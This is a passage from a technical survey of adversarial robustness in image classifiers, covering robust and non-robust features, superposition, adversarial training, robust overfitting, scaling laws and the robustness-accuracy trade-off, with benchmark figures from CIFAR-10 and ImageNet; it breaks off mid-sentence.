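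Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, they estimated that a robust network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had at most about a billion. These comparisons mix different quantities, since the law concerns ℓ2 slopes and training error, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images.

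More parameters make a small Lipschitz constant possible but don't guarantee that training will produce one. In the setting that Frei and colleagues study, the decision boundary stays close to the data no matter how wide the network is.

A large Lipschitz constant limits the radius that a Lipschitz certificate can guarantee, but it does not prove that the boundary is close to any example. With a constant of √d, an input with an output of 1 gets a certified radius of only 1/√d. The constant is the steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may be far from the data. Suppose a model with one input x computes 100x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1, and its training examples are at x = −1 and x = 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, so the certified radius is 0.01, but the boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely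 small average squared slope, even though their law of robustness implies that it must be steep somewhere.

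## Controlled experiments on what networks learn

The theorems about training cover two-layer networks and artificial data. For full-size image networks, researchers have instead changed the training images or the network's internal layout and studied the effect on nearby errors. This work has produced three explanations for these errors: faint but predictive patterns in the images, the huge range of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class, and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions.

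### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1:

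- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if the average of y·f(x + r) stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation r for each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if that worst-case average is negative.

In a simple example, pictures of one class are 0.25 brighter than mid-grey and pictures of the other are 0.25 darker. Each picture also contains a faint chequered pattern of height 0.01, which is reversed in the second class. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. If both features are scaled to equal 1 when they match the correct label, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.03 can lower the brightness only to 0.88, but it can lower the pattern to −2. A classifier that adds the two scaled features gives every unperturbed picture a score of 2, and perturbing the pattern lowers this to −1, which changes the predicted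 label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour brightness over the pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set to test whether real images contain such patterns. The first version keeps only the features that a robust network uses, which they took to be the activations just before the output of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they chose another training image at random, changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave the result x's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores still comes from the random starting image, so it does not help predict the label.

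They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
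| Ordinary, images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the larger budget from 0% to about 22%, so the training data affect the distance to the decision boundary. But most of the robust network's advantage did not carry over to the new network. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, though up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a Carlini–Wagner attack lowered them by no more than two points.

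### Learning from apparently wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then relabelled the image with that class. In one version of the dataset, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every image looks mislabelled to a person, with cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog".

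A new network trained on these images gave the true label to 43.7% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%. When the wrong training labels were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on the ImageNet version.

The "next class" version gives the stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible content would call real cats "deer" and score close to 0%. Only the perturbation links a cat image labelled "deer" to real deer. If perturbations towards "deer" exploited some quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not help the new network recognise real deer. It did recognise many of them, so the perturbations must contain something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer. This also suggests that perturbations transfer between models because different networks learn the same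 faint patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed classes with Gaussian distributions. If the two centres are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the most accurate classifier has the score x₁ + 10x₂. It misclassifies 7.9% of points, and its boundary is only 0.2 from each centre. Using x₁ alone increases that distance to 1 but raises the error rate to 15.9%. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary had the same score, but x₂ was always zero in their data. Here x₂ helps to tell the classes apart, so the tilted boundary is the optimal solution to the training problem.

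### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that robust features can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that a network gained from randomly relabelled images. The random labels are initially unrelated to visible content, but perturbing an image towards "cat" can make it very slightly more cat-like in ways that a person would recognise. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team said this was one reason they made the "next class" version, where the visible content points firmly to the wrong label.

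*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, another reply by Goh (2019), showed a gap in the definition. A useful, non-robust feature can be the sum of a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile one that predicts nothing. For example, if x₁ is robust and predicts the label, x₁ + 10x₂ counts as a useful, non-robust feature even when x₂ is always zero in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that such features could not have produced their results. An attack on x₁ + 10x₂ changes mostly x₂, so a new network trained on the relabelled points would learn either x₂, which is useless on real data, or x₁ with the labels reversed.

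The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed perturbations that contain almost no useful signal. Each step of the search pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, on the correct one. This removes whatever the networks have in common. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

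| | Projected gradient descent | Nakkiran's construction |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network, scored by the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. So for 98.6% of the images, the target network's boundary is within 8/255 in a direction that other networks do not share. Non-robust features therefore cannot fully explain why the boundary is so close.

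Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the labels are reversed. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it vulnerable.

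Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing "bugs" such as overfitting would not remove the ones that do. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, because networks also learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. They added that their own networks had learned more from the faint signal than from the visible content. This depends on the setting, though. In the table above, the network trained on ordinary PGD images did better on the shifted labels than on the true ones.

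### Do the features help with other tasks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They used a robust network and an ordinary one to make filtered datasets, as described above, and trained models on them without labels. Each model learned to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then measured how much each model had learned by adding a linear classifier on top. On CIFAR-10, models trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of models trained on the original images. With non-robust features, the lowest figure was 31%. Perturbations also transferred poorly between models trained on different tasks, even when the models had the same architecture.

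Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. That description is fair, but the features are no less predictive of the label. In these datasets, each "non-robust" image still looks like the random picture it started from. A model trained without labels to fill in missing patches will naturally learn about that picture rather than the faint pattern on top of it.

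Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on the robust dataset kept 18.9% robust accuracy, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, supervised and unsupervised models trained on robust datasets kept a few per cent at best in the comparison across tasks. This is a harder test, because changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.87.

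Other evidence suggests that people can recognize more in the shared part of a perturbation than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged the perturbations for each ImageNet photograph over 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the image. Outlines of the original object appeared, with light and dark reversed. Twelve people were shown only the perturbations, inverted and with the contrast increased, and chose the right class out of 20 with an average accuracy of 80.7%. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.02, the averaged perturbations also reduced the accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. But averaging keeps only what the networks have in common, so it would remove perturbations like Nakkiran's.

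### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues studied what they call a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes 0.9.

The main measure of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the samples' principal directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, while one direction with variance 1 and nine with variance 0.01 give about 1.2. A second method estimates the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but its estimates are too low when the true dimension is high.

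| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 dimensions with about 20 uses one number from each column, but either column alone shows a large gap. CLIP gave similar results, with more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even for a "class" described by a string of random letters.

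Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy, and their sets tended to be farther from random noise. The average squared ℓ2 distance from noise to the set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones, compared with 512 between two random points in the cube. The measured distances to the sets are upper bounds. Distances from real images were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern.

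Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space must be close to every image. They support this with a model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For D = 3,072, the first term falls from 509 at 20 dimensions to 2 at 3,060. But the second term depends on size. If R is 1, it is 466 at 3,060 dimensions, so the small, high-dimensional set is almost as far away as the low-dimensional one. Dimension alone therefore does not bring a set close.

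The sampling method also makes it likely that causation runs partly the other way, from the distance to the boundary to the measured dimension. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If the boundary of the set is nearby, the search stops almost at once and the samples are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension is high. For example, if the average squared distance moved were 1, the participation ratio would still be about 2,700 or more even if every move lay along a single line. If a network's boundary is far away, the search travels farther and can replace more of the noise with structure.

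The samples from standard networks look as this explanation predicts. Their variances cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's 0.083, and the samples, like the noise, have equal power at all spatial frequencies. The threshold of 0.9 adds to the contrast between standard and robust networks' samples. Standard networks often give real images a probability above 0.95, but robust networks give the images they label correctly only 0.6 to 0.7, so the search has to find unusually extreme examples for robust networks.

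For any network whose probabilities vary continuously, the set of inputs with probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, because an input with probability 0.91 stays above 0.9 under every small enough change. The participation ratio measures only how widely the samples spread, which depends on how the search chose them. Measuring the dimension of only the samples that began as real images could test this. If it fell to near 10 for a standard network, the figure of 3,060 would mostly reflect the starting noise.

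The correlation is still informative about distance because it shows that a small change can make a standard network confidently assign almost any noise image to any class. Robust networks differ from standard ones in kind as well as degree. In the most robust of the four networks whose samples the paper compares, the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from pure noise.

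### Superposition

The third account concerns superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm when few features are active at once, as in most natural inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

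Suppose a layer holds 100 features of equal length, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Changing one input by 1 shifts its own feature's reading by 1. Spreading a change of the same ℓ2 length over all the overlapping features shifts that reading by √(100/20), or about 2.2, so an attacker needs less than half the perturbation to produce the same shift. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

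Gorton and Lewis extended this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased both superposition and vulnerability, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These networks have no classes, so "vulnerability" here means a larger reconstruction error, which is not a direct measure of distance to a decision boundary.

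For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpreted as less superposition. This measure is indirect, since activations could also become easier to reconstruct for other reasons. In the last stage of the network, images perturbed by projected gradient descent activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

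In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial classification task in which the input lists evidence for each class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The true label can therefore be recalculated after any perturbation, so an attack counts only if the network misclassifies the perturbed input. The network has to pass the evidence through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget tested. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions almost matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on how similarly the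 networks had arranged their features.

The evidence is weaker for real images. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions in their last layer and can still have 0% robust accuracy, so crowding among the class directions is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability. Earlier layers may be more crowded. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

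### Predictions that separate the accounts

The accounts overlap, but they predict different results for a network with more dimensions trained on the same images. The boundary should move away from the images if superposition is the main cause, but stay close if non-robust features are, because the network can still learn the same faint patterns. The results on the artificial task favour superposition. For real images, Paiton and colleagues compared two networks, and the much larger one had almost the same distances as the smaller one after ordinary training. This is weak evidence against superposition, since a larger network may use the extra dimensions to represent more features. Gorton and Lewis point out that nobody has a way to control superposition in real models.

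The reverse experiment filters the training images, and the non-robust features account predicts the resulting gain in robust accuracy. Superposition could also explain the gain, if a network trained on filtered images has fewer features to store. Measuring superposition in networks trained on filtered and unfiltered images would help decide between the two explanations.

A sharper test would use learning from relabelled images, which Gorton and Lewis suggest works because perturbations activate overlapping mixtures of useful features. If so, a new network should learn much less when its features are arranged differently from those of the attacked network, whereas the arrangement should matter little if the signal is in the images. The test could use networks from the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, which include both similar and dissimilar arrangements.

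The perceptual-manifold account predicts that shrinking the set of confidently classified inputs by any method will move the boundary away from real images. Researchers could test this by training a network to be unsure about noise, without showing it adversarial examples. If the set's measured dimension fell but real images stayed just as close to the boundary, the high dimension would be a symptom of the nearby boundary rather than its cause.

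## Adversarial training and how far it moves the boundary

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains a network on perturbed images. It moves the decision boundary farther from most images, but the average distance is still small. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance was about eight or nine of the 256 brightness steps. Much of the later progress has come from more training images and larger networks.

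### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of max loss(θ, x + r, y), where the maximum is over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. One training step takes a batch of images and proceeds as follows:

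1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Run a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the perturbed images.

The next training step needs a new search for a perturbation because the boundary has moved. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights while holding the perturbation fixed if the loss is smooth and the search has found the perturbation that maximizes it. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

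For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁. With w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, ε = 1 lowers the score to 13, and ε = 3 lowers it to −1. The worst-case score stays above zero exactly when the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is greater than ε. Adversarial training of a deep network aims to keep this distance above ε for every training image.

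Mądry and colleagues described a small adversarial loss as a guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed. That guarantee requires the exact maximum of the loss over the allowed perturbations, which PGD may not find, and it would apply only to the training images.

Adversarial training can fail badly when it uses a one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.89% but a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the same method gave a robust accuracy of 61.58%.

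Trained with PGD, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255. Some networks that were large enough to learn from unmodified images were too small to learn anything from perturbed ones, and predicted the same class every time. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated boundary needed to separate whole boxes around the images rather than just the images themselves.

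### Maximising each image's distance

Training with a fixed perturbation budget can move the boundary closer to images that are already near it. Suppose an image's logit margin falls evenly along a line from 1 at the image to −1 at distance 2, crossing zero at distance 1. Training with ε = 2 computes the loss at distance 2, so an update that raised the margin there from −1 to −0.5 would reduce the loss, even if it also moved the zero crossing from distance 1 to 0.8.

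Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved that reducing the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary if ε is below that distance, but only an upper bound if ε is above it. Their alternative, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, sets a separate perturbation limit for each image. For every correctly classified training image, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the classification and lowers the loss at that point. The correct class then scores highest where it previously tied with another class, so the boundary moves away from the image. MMA training skips this step for images whose distance has reached a chosen cap, and uses ordinary training for misclassified images. The search uses PGD and can miss shorter perturbations, so MMA training gives no guarantee either.

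Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of them had a distance below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Part of the difference may come from images that the networks misclassified, since those have a distance of zero in this measurement.

They also tested networks at ℓ∞ budgets far from the one used in training. The budgets and distances below are in units of 1/255, and the other figures are percentages:

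| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 24 | Budget 32 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| PGD, ε raised gradually to 24 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| MMA, cap of 32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
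| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

The last column gives the approximate area under each robust accuracy curve, a measure of the average distance to the boundary. Doubling the PGD training budget from 8 to 16 increased this average by less than a tenth. Robust accuracy rose for large perturbations and fell for small ones, so the larger training budget mostly redistributed the distances among the images.

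PGD training with a fixed budget of 24 left accuracy at about 10%, the level of guessing. Raising the budget gradually from zero avoided this failure, as the theory predicts, because the budget starts out smaller than most inputs' distances to the decision boundary.

The figures for MMA are probably too high. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the MMA network at 41.44% for a budget of 8/255, almost six points below the original result. Its figure for TRADES is 53.08%, close to the one in the table.

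### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can move the boundary much farther from the training images than from new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without the attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robustness was small, and the network classified around 90% of test images correctly under attack.

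Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. Ordinary networks can usually be trained for a very long time without losing test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks lose a great deal of robust test accuracy when they overfit. This happened on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, including regularisation and adding altered copies of the training images, but none of them alone worked significantly better than stopping the training early.

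Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust learning needs more examples, and proved it for an artificial problem. The problem has two classes with opposite centres in d dimensions, and the centres' coordinates have a typical size of 1. Each coordinate of an example also contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4) times a small constant. A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights labels 99% of new inputs correctly, because the signal in the weights adds up to about d over all the coordinates while most of the noise cancels.

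An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is about ε·d·d^(1/4) because the noise dominates the weights. This exceeds the signal unless ε is below about d^(−1/4). Averaging n training examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so a robust classifier needs about ε²√d examples. For a fixed ε, this number grows as √d, even though one example is enough for ordinary accuracy at any d. No learning method can do much better, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is always close to 50%.

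The result depends on the data. If every value is −1 or 1, as in a purely black-and-white image, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robust training needs no more examples than ordinary training. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is so much easier to achieve on them. Adding a rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed for robust training.

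Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a sufficiently large network can fit its perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data meet some other conditions. Overfitting is therefore not always harmful, although they also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. This doesn't contradict the claim that robust learning needs more data, because it concerns how much clean accuracy is lost by training for robustness.

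### More images and larger networks

The extra images do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into the error on unmodified images and a term that measures how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Only the first depends on the true labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce the second. Their method improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

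Later work added images produced by generative models. The lists that Croce and colleagues maintain include several networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16, which give a rough measure of the benefit at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.14% |
| With additional photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 66.10% |
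| With images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training methods also differed between years, so the images may not account for the whole increase. However, the two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and differ by almost nine points. Robust accuracy also rose with network size. Among the 2021 paper's networks trained with 100 million generated images, it was 58.50% for a small ResNet, 63.38% for a medium-sized WideResNet and 66.10% for the large one.

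Changes to the network or the training method have added less when the data stayed the same. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, inserted a module that rescales a network's internal activations. The module raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 49.12% to 58.66% under a 20-step PGD attack, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under the stronger attack.

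### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing almost every image only once. Longer training then meant more new images instead of more repetition. They fitted the results with a formula of the form

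loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

According to this formula, as computing power increases, N and D should grow at about the same rate as each other, provided that the generated images are good. The previous record network, which had 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation. A larger training run then reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

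The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Approaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the record network took a little over 10²¹. This extrapolation covers nearly nine orders of magnitude and is based on one family of networks and one dataset. The ceiling also depends on a separate conversion from loss to accuracy, because a positive minimum loss does not by itself imply wrong labels. The prediction is good evidence that scaling up current methods will take a great deal of computation, but weaker evidence that robust accuracy is limited to about 90%.

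Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could do better. Three members of their team labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that the record network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team's accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the originals, which means they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The perturbations therefore explain only about 60% to 70% of the human errors. In addition, the attack targeted the network rather than people. Perturbations designed to fool people might have fooled them more often, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figure does not measure how people would perform under such an attack.

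They classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of four judges, one of which was GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so on these judgments most of its errors are real.

### The best listed results

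Croce and colleagues still list the 73.71% network as the best for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so about a fifth of the test images are labeled correctly but have an adversarial example within the budget.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record of 75.28%, set by a network called MeanSparse with 93.6% clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues list MeanSparse at 73.10%. If both figures refer to the same network, the lower one is the better estimate. Bunzel's survey covers 186 models, none from after 2024.

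The best listed figures for the main test settings are:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but have a hundred classes instead of ten. The ImageNet figure comes from a large transformer and is about twice the 29.22% that a 2019 ResNet-50 reached, but the ImageNet perturbation budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget.

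### Other norms and kinds of change

Robustness in one norm implies little about robustness in others. Suppose training moved the decision boundary more than 8/255 away from every input in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary would also be more than 8/255, or about 0.031, which is only about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

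The gap is clearest when an attacker changes only a few pixels, because each pixel can change by far more than the training budget. *SparsePGD Poster* reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their accuracy fell from 87.4% and 84.6% on clean images to 5.3% and 6.7% when an attacker could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports accuracies of 61.2% to 65.5% at the same limit for networks trained on few-pixel perturbations.

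Attacks of this kind are still improving. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new few-pixel attack succeeded in 455 CIFAR-10 cases where an earlier combination of attacks failed, while the combination succeeded in 263 cases where the new attack failed. Robust accuracy measured with either one alone is therefore too high.

Testing against many kinds of attack lowers measured accuracy further. Talluri describes a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When only the worst result for each model was counted, accuracy was below random guessing.

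Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are corrupted in ways not designed to cause errors. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training can improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption. One large network with ℓ∞ adversarial training and extra data reached 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network.

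## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different ℓ∞ budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. Mixing unperturbed images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

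The loss of accuracy could be unavoidable, if the data allow no classifier that is both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one. It could also come from current training methods or from too few training images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for some data distributions. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature has a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

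With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and predicts the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, which makes the average predict the wrong label 99.9% of the time. Reversing the strong feature's sign would take a change of more than 1.

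The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that combine the features in complicated ways. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

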